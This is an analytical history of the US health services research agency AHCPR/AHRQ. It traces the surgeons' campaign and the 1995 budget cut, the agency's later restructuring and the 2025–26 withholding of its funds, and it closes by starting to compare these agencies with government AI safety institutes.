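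Kessler (1994), the district judge in *Sofamor Danek Group, Inc. v. Clinton*, rejected the company's claim shortly before the guideline's release. She found that the panel's advice was for doctors and patients, and that a confidential 182-page draft contained no recommendation to a federal agency. She also refused to delay publication. The company feared that surgeons would do fewer fusions with its devices, but she called this harm "speculative and remote". A delay would also keep useful information from the public about a problem that was said to cost society as much as $50 billion a year. Spinal fusion continued to grow, which suggests she was right to doubt the company's forecast.

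Three appeals judges agreed with her on August 4, 1995. Rogers, writing for the court, distinguished the government's purpose in setting up a committee from how officials might later use its work. The same section of the 1989 law also created an advisory council for AHCPR, and Congress had made clear that the act applied to that council, which showed that Congress knew how to set up an advisory committee when it wanted one. In October, Sofamor Danek asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the ruling stood.

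The ban on officials changing a guideline helped AHCPR in court. An ordinary advisory committee makes recommendations that an agency can accept, alter or ignore. Days and colleagues argued that the back pain panel did not give that kind of advice, because the panel itself made all the key decisions about the guideline. The guideline carried a notice that the health department did not necessarily endorse it. This distinction was much less useful in Congress, where members held AHCPR responsible for the guideline.

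The company had also passed up several chances to influence the panel. It did not respond when AHCPR invited nominations in 1991. It sent no speaker or written material to the 1992 meeting, where 21 people spoke, including representatives of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons and the insurer Liberty Mutual. It later ignored an offer to appear before the panel as a technical expert. This record weakened the complaint that the panel had shut people out, though it did not make the company's reading of the law wrong.

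Sofamor Danek may have had more at stake than future sales. In its *Letter to the Wall Street Journal* (1996), the neurosurgeons' association (AANS) defended the company after the newspaper reported that mass lawsuits over pedicle screws might destroy the company. A federal document skeptical of back surgery could have helped the plaintiffs' lawyers, even though this one said little about fusion.

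### A new majority looks for cuts

The Republicans who took over the House in January 1995 had promised to balance the federal budget and close programs they considered unnecessary. Speaker Newt Gingrich relied heavily on the Appropriations Committee to do this. According to Ginieczki, Gingrich had Republicans on the committee sign a "letter of fidelity" to the leadership's plan for cuts. A former member of the subcommittee that handled health spending recalled that Gingrich had to approve the subcommittee's figures before its bill reached the House floor.

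AHCPR had a particular problem with this majority because it had worked on the Clinton administration's health plan. In 1993 and 1994 the administration used the agency as an information clearinghouse for the plan, and the White House task force asked it to run data on proposals it was considering and advise on their cost. This work brought AHCPR attention from people who had never cared about health services research. But the plan failed in Congress, and to many Republicans it represented what they disliked about Clinton's approach to government.

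The House Budget Committee's report justified ending AHCPR's funding by complaining that the agency had "performed an advocacy role in the health care debate the past 2 years" while its budget grew. The work Ginieczki describes was mostly calculation, which is ordinary work for a federal research agency to do for the president's staff. Still, opponents of the plan had little reason to trust estimates prepared for the people promoting it, and the word "policy" in the agency's name probably added to their distrust.

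AHCPR was one of 140 programs on the Budget Committee's "hit list", according to Washington Monthly. The list could not close any program by itself because it accompanied a budget resolution, Congress's yearly plan for total spending, which is not a law. The Appropriations Committee has to stay within the plan's totals but can decide which programs to cut. *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel*, published that June in a Pharma Intelligence trade newsletter, noted that the budget resolution assumed AHCPR's elimination. In this sense, the House voted for a budget without AHCPR when it adopted its resolution in May.

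The agency's new administrator, Clifton Gaus, also had a difficult hearing before the appropriations subcommittee, where he asked for 19 percent more money. Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican, replied that a country going so quickly into debt could not afford it. Bonilla then said he had heard from reputable orthopedic surgeons that the back pain study was biased against them, and that once such a perception became strong, "it may as well be real, whether it is or not".

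The subcommittee's chairman, Illinois Republican John Porter, was more sympathetic. He thought the back pain guideline was generally credible, but he asked why AHCPR needed to produce guidelines at all. Republican staff could also cite criticisms of the guideline program by the General Accounting Office, the Office of Technology Assessment and the commission that advised Congress on Medicare's payments to doctors. These criticisms concerned how well the program worked and had little to do with whether the back pain panel had been fair to surgeons.

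### The surgeons go to Congress

Neil Kahanovitz, the surgeon from Arlington, Virginia, who had spoken at the panel's public meeting, responded to the dispute about surgery by founding the Center for Patient Advocacy to lobby against AHCPR. The group organized letters urging members of Congress to end the agency's funding.

According to the history by Gray and colleagues that The New Republic excerpts, Kahanovitz also used personal contacts to win the support of four House Republicans: Bonilla, Sam Johnson and Joe Barton of Texas, and Gerald Solomon of New York. One of Bonilla's staff members was Kahanovitz's patient, and Bonilla sat on the subcommittee that wrote AHCPR's budget. Solomon chaired the committee that set the terms of debate on the House floor. Bonilla, Johnson and Solomon led the effort to end the agency's funding, and they repeated the argument that it was wasting taxpayers'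 money on unsound research.

Other accounts put more emphasis on Texas. Managed Care's *Washington Watch* (1999) reports that spine surgeons from the state lobbied its members of Congress, and Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* also describes a campaign by Texas surgeons. California Healthline's *AHCPR* attributes the Texans' influence on the cut only to what "some say". Three of Kahanovitz's four allies represented Texas, so the two accounts are compatible. The surgeons there may have been working with him or lobbying the same people separately.

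It is harder to say how far NASS, the spine surgeons' society, was responsible. Gray and colleagues trace the campaign to an association of back surgeons, but they describe in detail only the lobbying by Kahanovitz and his group. NASS had certainly supplied the argument in its 1994 letter to *Spine*, months before Republicans controlled either chamber of Congress.

Richard Deyo, who led the research team and sat on the guideline panel, thought this kind of pressure went beyond normal criticism. In *The messenger under attack*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Deyo, Psaty and colleagues (1997) accused special-interest groups of intimidating researchers. They described the dispute over back surgery alongside attacks on research into blood pressure drugs and into chemical sensitivity, a condition in which people report becoming ill from everyday chemicals. The problem was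 not confined to surgeons, since the other two cases involved drug companies and patients' advocates.

The journal published several replies that October. *Intimidation of researchers by special-interest groups* (Donnay, Baker and colleagues, 1997) includes replies from the spine specialists S. R. Garfin and J. A. Saal. Deyo answered the critics in the same issue.

The word "intimidation" suits the surgeons' attempt to close AHCPR better than it suits NASS's letter. The letter was mainly an argument about methods, and researchers whose work might affect people's treatment have to put up with hostile letters. Abolishing AHCPR, which had paid for the study, would have ended hundreds of projects that had nothing to do with backs, and other researchers might reasonably have concluded that it was safer to avoid questions that mattered to a well-organized profession. But surgeons were also entitled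 to tell Congress that they thought a program was a waste of money. Deyo was not a neutral judge of what counted as intimidation, because the surgeons were attacking his work.

### From zero to $125 million

AHCPR's supporters in the Senate began defending it before the House had written its spending bill. On May 25, 1995, Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, reminded colleagues that members of both parties had helped create the agency, including Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who had opposed the National Center in 1981 (Congressional Record, 1995). Rockefeller also cited an Institute of Medicine estimate that AHCPR's technology assessments saved Medicare at least $200 million a year. If the estimate was correct, the assessments, a small part of AHCPR's work, saved more than the whole agency cost.

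The House Appropriations Committee did not follow the Budget Committee's advice. On August 2, Porter told the House that his committee's bill gave AHCPR $125.5 million, a cut of 21 percent. Other figures he gave, in the Congressional Record for that day, put this in context:

- The bill reduced the spending it controlled by 9 percent overall, and by 3.5 percent in the health department.
- It ended 170 programs, which had received a total of $4.9 billion in 1995.
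- It cut the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers at work, by 25 percent.
- It raised the budget of NIH by $642 million, or 5.7 percent.

AHCPR therefore did badly, but much better than the programs the committee closed. The increase for NIH was about four times AHCPR's entire 1995 budget, so the committee was not opposed to medical research in general.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Ginieczki reports that Johnson offered an amendment on the House floor to remove all of AHCPR's money, partly because a small share of it came from Medicare's trust funds. The amendment failed, but the House still lowered the figure to $65 million. Washington Monthly reports that the House voted to eliminate the agency's funding and that its critics there called it the "Agency for High Cost Publications and Research".

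Ginieczki's version is more detailed and probably right about the spending bill. The magazine may have had the budget resolution in mind. The Congressional Record's digest of the August 3 debate lists no amendment that mentions AHCPR, but it lists a successful one by "Johnson of Texas" that added $150 million for schools and vocational education. If Sam Johnson offered that amendment and took part of the money from AHCPR, this would explain why the agency lost about $60 million on the floor rather than all its funding. But Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Democrat, also represented Texas, so the amendment could have been hers.

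Gray and colleagues call the deeper cut, to $65 million, "illusory". Before the vote, Porter and Bill Thomas, a California Republican, had made an agreement with Bob Livingston, the Republican who chaired the full Appropriations Committee. The House leadership would accept the Senate's figure, whatever it was, when the two chambers negotiated a final bill. David Obey of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Democrat, joined the agreement, although he called the bill as a whole the worst he had seen in 25 years. The House passed it by 219 to 208.

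The agreement let AHCPR's opponents show the surgeons a large cut without closing the agency. Several powerful members had arranged for AHCPR to survive by the time the House voted in August, so it was probably in most danger in the spring, after the Budget Committee proposed to abolish it and before the Appropriations Committee decided to fund it.

The Senate still had to propose a reasonable figure. Bill Frist, a Tennessee transplant surgeon who had just become a Republican senator, writes in *The Future for The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality* that the Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt, a friend and former teacher, urgently asked him for help while he was still unpacking. He says he "fought to save" the agency. Frist was probably a useful ally, since it was harder to dismiss a surgeon from the majority party as an enemy of doctors. But the Senate settled on about $125 million,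 the figure Porter's committee had already proposed, so House Republicans deserve some of the credit that later accounts give to the Senate.

On September 5 the Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, added to the Congressional Record an article by three former members of Congress: George Mitchell, a Democrat, and David Durenberger and Willis Gradison, both Republicans. They pointed out that the American Medical Association, the American College of Physicians and the American Society of Internal Medicine had all supported AHCPR's creation. Gradison was by then president of the Health Insurance Association of America, so senators could see that the insurance industry's chief lobbyist valued the agency.

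The article argued that AHCPR was an "honest broker" because it neither regulated health care nor paid for it. It also claimed that wider use of the back pain guideline could save billions of dollars a year. This was a good argument to make to a Congress that wanted to spend less, but the surgeons feared those savings. The evidence was also weak. The example under back pain was a Mississippi hospital that had used AHCPR's guideline on acute pain, not the one on backs, to shorten surgical patients' stays by a day. Daschle undersold his own case by telling senators that the agency cost a little more than a dollar per American, when it cost about 60 cents.

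The fiscal year began on October 1, 1995, with no final spending bill for the health department. Clinton and the Republican Congress fought over the budget through the winter, and their dispute partially shut down the government twice. In April 1996, nearly seven months late, they agreed on a law that gave AHCPR $125.2 million.

The House subcommittee threatened AHCPR's funding once more that June, after the agency had told Congress that it would stop producing guidelines. Gaus (1996) reported in *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* that the subcommittee cut $19 million from AHCPR's proposed budget for the next year, then restored it later the same day after what he called broad support from the health care industry. Without the reversal, AHCPR would have had about $106 million, a third less than in 1995. Gaus called the day a "turning point". He had reason to sound optimistic as head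 of the agency, but Congress did increase AHCPR's budget that fall.

### How large was the cut?

The figures below come from the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's *Appropriation History Table* (1998). They are in millions of dollars and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 97.7 | |
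| 1991 | 108.9 | 115.1 | +18% |
| 1992 | 122.0 | 119.8 | +4% |
| 1993 | 125.1 | 128.0 | +7% |
| 1994 | 158.0 | 154.4 | +21% |
| 1995 | 171.4 | 159.4 | +3% |
| 1996 | 193.5 | 125.2 | −21% |
| 1997 | 143.8 | 143.5 | +15% |
| 1998 | 149.0 | 146.4 | +2% |

AHCPR's appropriation fell from $159.4 million in 1995 to $125.2 million in 1996, a cut of $34.2 million, or 21.5 percent. This is the best single measure of what Congress did to the agency. The $163 million that Jaggar and the House Budget Committee used is slightly higher than AHCPR's own figure for 1995 and would make the cut 23 percent.

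Some accounts mention a 25 percent cut, which Ginieczki gives as the reduction AHCPR had to make in its existing research grants and contracts. An agency can't easily reduce its rent or dismiss staff in the middle of a year, so its research projects may have had to absorb most of the cut. If $137 million of AHCPR's 1995 budget was for grants and contracts, taking the whole $34.2 million from them would have reduced them by 25 percent, although the total budget fell by a smaller percentage.

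An AHCPR spokeswoman said in Managed Care in 1999 that Congress had cut the agency in half, but the appropriations do not support this. She may have been thinking of the House vote, since $65 million was about half of what the Appropriations Committee had proposed and 41 percent of the 1995 budget, but that figure never became law.

AHCPR got 35 percent less than the $193.5 million Clinton had requested. The cut left its budget slightly below the 1993 level, which Congress had approved before he took office, so the agency lost everything it had gained during his presidency. It got about half of the lost money back in 1997.

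### The agency that did close

Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was on the same list of 140 programs, closed at the end of September 1995. OTA cost about $22 million a year and studied subjects from missile defense to farming, as well as medicine. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised its work. Congress stopped funding OTA, as it had done with the National Center in 1981, but did not repeal the law that had created the office.

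No profession ran a campaign against OTA like the one against AHCPR. Some Republicans resented OTA for doubting that President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program would work, but the main argument for closing it was that Congress should cut its own spending before asking others to accept cuts. OTA's supporters praised its reports, but few people outside its staff depended on it for their income. AHCPR paid for research at universities around the country, and a Democratic president wanted to expand the agency.

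In June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version of OTA, but the Senate insisted on closing it. The chambers' positions were reversed on AHCPR, so it is hard to explain that agency's trouble by the zeal of House Republicans alone. Individual members with strong views about a particular agency evidently made a difference, and Kahanovitz had found several.

OTA's closure shows that in 1995 an information agency could lose all its funding even if it hadn't offended a group of surgeons. But OTA and AHCPR differed in too many other ways to infer from this what would have happened to AHCPR if it hadn't offended surgeons.

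### How much did the surgeons matter?

The timing suggests that back surgeons could not have nearly destroyed AHCPR alone, although the popular version of the story is that they did so because it criticized back surgery. Eye surgeons attacked an AHCPR research team in 1993. In 1994 NASS complained about wasted money, and Sofamor Danek went to court. Democrats controlled Congress throughout this period, and AHCPR's appropriation rose by 21 percent for 1994 and another 3 percent for 1995. The objections threatened the agency's existence only after Republicans won control of Congress.

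The Budget Committee's stated reason for abolishing AHCPR also had nothing to do with back pain. The committee may have left out the surgeons because they would have been awkward to cite in public, but its members clearly felt strongly about their complaint over Clinton's health plan. Gray and colleagues argue that House Republicans were sympathetic to the surgeons because they "were prepared to believe the worst about the agency".

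The general drive to cut spending doesn't explain enough either. The Appropriations Committee cut AHCPR six times as deeply, in percentage terms, as the health department's discretionary spending as a whole, while increasing NIH's budget. Something about AHCPR must have made it a more attractive target than most. The closest match in Porter's figures is the workplace safety institute, which lost 25 percent. Republicans had their own reasons to dislike that institute, because its research could lead to expensive rules for employers, but it had no dispute with spine surgeons. A cut of about this size was therefore quite possible without Kahanovitz.

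The surgeons' influence is easiest to see on the House floor, where members recruited to their cause used their arguments in trying to remove the rest of AHCPR's money. But the agreement with Livingston canceled the effect of the floor vote, and AHCPR ended up with almost exactly what the committee had proposed. If the surgeons affected the final amount, they probably did so earlier, through Bonilla's place on the subcommittee. His questions to Gaus show that he had their complaints in mind when the subcommittee was considering AHCPR's budget. It is impossible to tell how much of the $34 million cut resulted from their influence.

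AHCPR probably came close to abolition because the Clinton plan made it a target, the drive for a balanced budget gave Republicans an occasion to attack it, and the surgeons gave them a specific grievance and a few determined leaders. The surgeons had more influence over the guideline program than over the agency's survival, since even Porter, who wanted to keep AHCPR, doubted that it should produce guidelines.

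Gray, Gusmano and Collins offer a broader explanation in *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research*. They argue that since the late 1980s, supporters of health services research had improved the field's place in the bureaucracy, marketed it better and built up groups that wanted its results. These strategies brought in more money but also nearly destroyed AHCPR. For example, working on the Clinton plan won the agency an important customer in the White House, but it also gave the president's opponents a reason to distrust the agency. The guidelines likewise made the research useful to doctors and insurers, and so gave surgeons a reason to fight it.

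This fits the budget figures well. AHCPR's appropriation grew by 63 percent in its first five years, and the largest increase came while it was helping with the Clinton plan. A quieter agency would probably have avoided the Budget Committee's attention, but it might also have had a small budget. AHCPR's obscure predecessor, a research center, lost most of its purchasing power in the 1970s although it had made no particular enemies.

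## What did AHCPR give up to survive, and has it been safe since?

AHCPR gave up writing guidelines. From 1997 it paid research centers to review the evidence on treatments and mostly left the recommendations to others. In 1999 Congress passed a new law governing the agency, renamed it and gave it more money. But House Republicans tried to close it in 2012 and 2015, and since 2025 the Trump administration has stopped most of its work. There is no good evidence that an aggrieved profession was behind any of these later attacks.

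### Reviews without recommendations

AHCPR ended the guideline program in 1996 and replaced it the next year with Evidence-based Practice Centers, at first 12 universities and research organizations in the United States and Canada. Medical societies, insurers and other federal agencies propose questions, such as whether a certain drug relieves back pain. If the agency accepts a question, a center searches for studies, judges how reliable they are and reports what they show. The organization that asked for the report then decides what to tell doctors.

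The old guideline panels had both reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. Now medical societies would make the recommendations, so a surgeon who disliked one would have to complain to the society that made it.

The second replacement was the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a public collection of guidelines that other organizations had written. AHRQ lists the AMA and the American Association of Health Plans, an insurers' group, as its partners in the project. If two medical societies disagreed about an operation, the clearinghouse could publish both guidelines without the agency having to choose between them.

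AHCPR continued to support some recommendations. In 1995, the year Congress nearly abolished it, the agency began supporting the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of volunteers that advises on screening tests and other preventive care. The agency supplies the panel's staff and evidence, but the volunteers decide what to recommend.

### The 1999 law

AHCPR's authorization had lapsed, and Congress was keeping the agency open through yearly spending bills. Renewing the authorization gave Congress a chance to restate the agency's job.

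A House subcommittee approved the new name and mission unanimously, and California Healthline reported that the bill directed the agency toward working with the private sector. Clinica's *Legislation to change US agency's responsibilities* describes the version the House then passed. That version freed the agency from providing guidelines and standards of care but kept its research on whether treatments work and are worth their cost. It also required the agency to publish the methods it used in technology assessments.

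The Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, *Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999*, 1999) and passed a substitute text on November 3, 1999. The House accepted the Senate's version on November 18, and President Clinton signed it on December 6. Bill Frist, the surgeon who had defended AHCPR in 1995, sponsored the law. Its supporters included Edward Kennedy and Henry Waxman, who had fought for the National Center two decades earlier.

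The law made AHRQ the lead federal agency for research on the quality of care. It also gave the agency's primary care research center a firm legal basis, according to Sweeney and Rose (2000) in *Federal Research Agency Receives New Name and More Funding*. *House Passes AHCPR Reauthorization Ready to be Signed by President* explains that a new Office of Priority Populations would study care for groups such as children, the elderly and people with low incomes.

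The law also provided that AHRQ "shall not mandate national standards of clinical practice", and required recommendations from its projects to carry a disclaimer to that effect. This was a minor restriction, because AHCPR's guidelines had never been binding and the agency could still publish advice. More importantly, Congress repealed the 1989 instruction to arrange for guidelines, so AHRQ no longer had a duty to produce them.

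Removing "policy" from the agency's name was an even smaller concession. Managed Care reports that the agency's opponents, led by Texas spine surgeons, had argued that it was trying to set policy. The House and Senate bills both dropped the word, but AHRQ could still study how payment rules affected care, which is policy research in the ordinary sense.

Support was overwhelming partly because most of the reasons for attacking the agency in 1995 were gone. The guideline program no longer existed, Clinton's health plan had failed five years earlier, and the federal budget was in surplus. The AMA and the insurers were now partners in the clearinghouse. John Eisenberg, who had run the agency since 1997, called the vote the culmination of "a period of rebuilding" in a press release from AHRQ (1999).

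The Institute of Medicine released *To Err Is Human*, its study of deaths from medical mistakes, on November 29, after both chambers had voted, so the study cannot have done much to pass the law. But it helps explain why AHRQ became best known for its work on patient safety. The agency's official history features the study prominently, and AHRQ says it "galvanized" health care and helped give the agency its current role.

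Congress also increased the agency's budget by 19 percent, from $172.8 million to $205 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, AHRQ had more money than AHCPR did before the 1996 cut.

### Did the agency start avoiding trouble?

Supporters of the new arrangement could say that reviewing evidence and giving advice are different jobs. A review can show that an operation relieves pain in some patients and injures others. Whether the relief is worth the risk depends partly on values, and a federal agency has no special right to decide that. Doctors also seemed to trust their own societies' guidelines more.

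A less flattering view is that the agency had learned to avoid conclusions that anyone might object to. It left those conclusions to medical societies, which have their members' interests to protect.

A 2017 guideline on low back pain shows the division of labor working as intended. The American College of Physicians wrote it using an evidence review that AHRQ had commissioned. AHCPR's panel had recommended acetaminophen in 1994, but the new review found that it worked no better than a placebo, and the College advised doctors to try other treatments first, such as heat, massage or spinal manipulation. A respected medical society had used the agency's evidence to correct the agency's own old advice, and Congress did not retaliate. However, the review covered only noninvasive treatments, so it gave surgeons no reason to object.

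AHRQ did return to surgery. In 2006, a Duke University group drafted an assessment of spinal fusion for the agency. It concluded that the evidence did not clearly show that fusion was better than nonsurgical care for worn discs, especially in patients over 65. This was close to what AHCPR's research team had found in 1992. The assessment went to Medicare's advisers, an audience that mattered much more to surgeons than family doctors did. AHRQ's willingness to take on this work suggests that it was not determined to avoid spine surgeons.

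The preventive task force caused much bigger disputes. In November 2009, while Congress was debating President Barack Obama's health reforms, it advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. Radiologists objected strongly, the health secretary assured women that federal policy had not changed, and Congress added a clause to the reform law so that insurers would not follow the new advice. In May 2012 the task force angered urologists by recommending against using the PSA blood test to screen men for prostate cancer. The urologists supported a bill to change how the task force worked and give specialists more of a say, but they did not ask Congress to close AHRQ.

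The better evidence for timidity is what AHRQ chose to study with its own grants. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of AHRQ’s Grant-Supported Research* (Gold, Lake and colleagues, 2008) counted 149 research grants on costs, markets and the organization of care between 1998 and 2006. Spending on them peaked at $19.3 million in 2002, then fell by almost three quarters, to about $5.1 million in both 2005 and 2006. Some of these studies could easily have annoyed people. One found that after a specialized heart hospital opened, doctors across the area did more procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

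But by then Congress was directing much of AHRQ's money to patient safety and computerized records, so the agency may have had little choice. Gold and colleagues also found that the research had influenced policy debates. AHRQ paid for this evaluation, and the evaluators chose grants for their case studies because they illustrated effective use, so it can't show how often policymakers used the research.

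Patient safety was a less contentious subject, because no medical specialty would oppose preventing infections. The agency could avoid powerful enemies and still do useful work. AHRQ reports that Michigan hospitals using one of its programs cut pneumonia among intensive care patients on ventilators by more than 70 percent, though the program may not account for the whole decline.

The kinder reading therefore fits the evidence reviews and the task force better, since both produced findings that specialists disliked. The other reading may explain some of AHRQ's choices about research grants, though Congress's instructions explain them at least as well. The agency clearly lost the ability to issue advice under its own name when no medical society wanted to give it.

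### The House tries again

The next serious threat followed another Democratic president's health reforms. In 2009 Congress included $1.1 billion in its economic stimulus law for comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments. AHRQ awarded $473 million for such research in 2010, more than its regular annual budget. Many Republicans thought the government would eventually use the results to ration care.

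In July 2012 a House appropriations subcommittee chaired by Denny Rehberg, a Montana Republican, approved a bill that would have closed AHRQ. The vote came two months after the task force's advice on prostate screening, so the urologists' anger may have hurt the agency. But the bill also barred the health department from spending its ordinary budget on patient-centered outcomes research, the term Obama's health law used for comparing treatments. This suggests that the main target was the health law and related research. The bill never reached the House floor.

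In 2015 the full House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would again have eliminated AHRQ. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, had written the bill under tight spending limits, and it would have given NIH $1.1 billion more. The Senate's version would have cut AHRQ by 35 percent, to $236 million. The final law gave AHRQ $334 million, 8 percent less than the year before, so it fared much better than AHCPR had in 1995.

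President Donald Trump's first administration proposed moving AHRQ's work into NIH, and Congress refused. The agency's guideline clearinghouse closed in July 2018, when AHRQ stopped paying the website's cost of roughly $1.2 million a year. ECRI, the nonprofit that had run the clearinghouse, opened a replacement later that year. Medical societies had used the site to publicize their guidelines, so they had little reason to want it closed. It seems that the agency had a tight budget and dropped a service that few voters had heard of.

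### An agency with money it doesn't spend

In March 2025 the health department announced a reorganization that would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy. Layoffs followed on April 1. AcademyHealth, the professional organization for health care researchers, found in federal records that AHRQ then approved no new grants, whereas it had approved nearly $6 million worth in the same period a year earlier. Payments to continue existing projects fell from more than $50 million to $23 million.

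AcademyHealth is hardly neutral, because its members depend on these grants, but other accounts agree with it. In *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, Allen (2026) reported in July 2026 that about 75 percent of the staff had left or lost their jobs, including everyone who managed grants. Congress had appropriated $345 million for fiscal year 2026, but AHRQ had spent less than $15 million of it, or about 4 percent, on grants. AHRQ also pays for surveys, databases and evidence reviews, so grants are only part of its spending, but this is very little for an agency that exists mainly to support research.

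A department spokesman blamed the delay in spending on the government shutdown of late 2025 and the late passage of the 2026 budget, according to Roll Call's *nobody answers the unraveling of a patient care research agency* (2026). He also said the agency was adjusting to the administration's priorities and would award new grants in the future. The shutdown could explain some of the delay in 2026, but not why AHRQ stopped making new grants in April 2025, six months before the shutdown began.

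On July 15, 2026, AHRQ told researchers that it was ending at least 104 grants; AcademyHealth later counted more than 150. Many of the grants supported junior researchers, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026). *Reimagining the Future of Health Research After Sweeping Cuts* (Hanson and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that the nearly identical letters described the grants as no longer in the "best interest of the federal government". NOTUS's *Trump Administration Cuts Off Health Care Research Grants Without Warning* adds that the department wanted to concentrate on issues like nutrition, autism and the "overmedication of children". The letters also listed patient safety as a priority, although many of the canceled grants funded patient safety research.

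The administration also argues in its 2027 budget request that much of AHRQ's research is "wasteful or duplicative of research conducted at NIH", and it proposes cutting the agency's budget by a third for that reason. Critics said much the same about the National Center in 1978. Some of the research does overlap, and Gold and colleagues found that researchers had turned to NIH when AHRQ's spending on research into costs and markets fell. But NIH staff told them that AHRQ was the natural place for that work.

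No surgeons or device makers appear in these accounts. The decisions came from the White House and from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who were cutting research across the department. Politics may have made AHRQ a more attractive target. Mole (2026), in *"Sabotage"*, quotes two health policy experts, Aaron Carroll and David Atkins, who argue that Republican leaders used to see unequal care as a basic problem of quality, but the subject has since become partisan. In 1999, Congress told AHRQ to study care for minorities and people with low incomes, and hardly anyone objected. Carroll runs AcademyHealth, so he too has a stake in the agency's survival.

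### Who controls the money?

The National Center closed in 1981 because Congress gave it no money. Congress has continued to fund AHRQ since 2025, but the administration has not spent the money. AHRQ's 1999 authorization expired in 2005 and Congress never renewed it, but that has made little difference because appropriations kept the agency operating.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold appropriated money. A president who asks Congress to cancel funds can hold them back for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the government must make the money available. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, reviews whether agencies follow the act.

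On October 7, 2026, GAO found that the health department had broken the law by withholding AHRQ's 2025 funds without notifying Congress, after laying off the staff who administered grants (*Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). The department had wide discretion over which research to support, but that did not allow it to leave the money unspent. AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Is Being Dismantled* estimates that $80 million of the $345 million for 2025 never reached researchers.

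In a second dispute over 2026 funding, Trump asked Congress on September 25, five days before the fiscal year ended, to cancel $27.7 million, or 8 percent, of AHRQ's appropriation. Martonicz (2026) explains in *Proposed AHRQ Cut Raises Questions About Infection Prevention Research and Support* that such a late request may let the money expire before Congress can act. The administration called the cut a first step toward concentrating on AHRQ's statistical work. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, opposed the maneuver. GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president could not withhold the money past the end of the year.

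Members of Congress have also challenged the July letters. The *Member Letter Regarding July 15 AHRQ Notices*, from Rep. Beyer's office, argues that the notices called the cancellations decisions not to make future awards, yet gave researchers duties that apply when a grant ends. Lawsuits over the delayed grants were still pending in October. GAO's findings may help the researchers, but they do not force the department to pay anyone, and a court victory would not by itself replace the staff who managed the grants.

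AHRQ still has support in Congress. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed about $330 million for 2027, only slightly less than in 2026. AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026) reports that the committee also told the agency to keep adequate staff and a working grant program, although many of these instructions are not binding. AHRQ's supporters have been fairly successful at defending its budget, but the money is not much use if the agency's leaders don't want to spend it.

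The preventive task force has also become less independent. No official could change an AHCPR guideline, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the health secretary can remove task force members and review their recommendations. By September 2026 the department had rebuilt the task force. AcademyHealth reports that some new members received ethics waivers despite significant financial interests, which raises a concern about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to judge.

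### A research institute outside the government

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in Obama's 2010 health law, is protected from some of these dangers. It funds research comparing treatments, much as AHCPR's research teams did, but it is a private nonprofit, so a health secretary cannot lay off its staff.

PCORI also has its own trust fund, so it doesn't need a new appropriation each year. The money comes from the Treasury and from a fee on insurers and employers' health plans. The fee started at $1 a year for each person covered and later rose. This funding makes PCORI more secure than AHCPR, which received very little of the trust fund money that Congress had planned for it.

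The law gave seats on PCORI's board to the groups most likely to complain. The head of GAO appointed 19 of the original 21 members, including three representing companies that make drugs, devices or tests and seven representing doctors, hospitals and other providers. At least one had to be a surgeon. The National Center's council had also reserved seats for industry, which did not save the center, but PCORI's board controls a much larger research budget.

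Congress also barred PCORI from using a dollar threshold per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. A QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Suppose a $400,000 treatment gives two patients ten more years each. One is in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a disability, so each year counts as 0.6 QALYs and the total gain is 6. The treatment costs $40,000 per QALY for the first patient and about $67,000 for the second, so an insurer with a limit of $50,000 per QALY would pay only for the first.

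This is a serious objection to using QALYs as a strict cutoff, and disability groups have raised it for years. But a body that cannot use any such threshold will find it harder to say when a slightly better treatment is not worth a much higher price. The law also bars Medicare from refusing to cover a treatment solely because of PCORI's research. Surgeons who feared in 1994 that a federal study would cost them their income would have found these rules reassuring.

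PCORI has still tested some operations. It paid for a trial of 1,552 adults with appendicitis, published in 2020. After a month, patients who took antibiotics were in about as good health as those who had surgery. Roughly three in ten of the antibiotics group had their appendix removed within 90 days, a figure that could be cited for or against operating. But critics, including Emanuel, Spiro and Huelskoetter (2016) in *Re-Evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute*, thought PCORI should spend more of its money on directly comparing treatments.

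In December 2019 Congress renewed the trust fund for ten years and told PCORI to take more account of the economic effects of treatments on patients. AHRQ receives 16 percent of the fund to spread research findings and train researchers, but it needs its own staff to spend the money, so the fund protects AHRQ much less than it protects PCORI. PCORI's opponents can try to let its funding lapse when the current law expires in 2029, whereas AHRQ's opponents can try to end its funding every year.

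## Do AI safety institutes share the weaknesses of these agencies?

AI safety institutes share some of these weaknesses. The United States and Britain each have a government office that tests advanced AI models, and neither has the legal protection or separate funding that would make it hard to close. But both have more support than the National Center had, partly because governments treat AI as a national security issue. The American office seems more likely to lose its independence to the White House or to the companies whose models it tests than to close.

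These conclusions are all inferences from how the offices work and who supports them, and the comparison with the health agencies is inaccurate in some respects.

### Two offices from 2023

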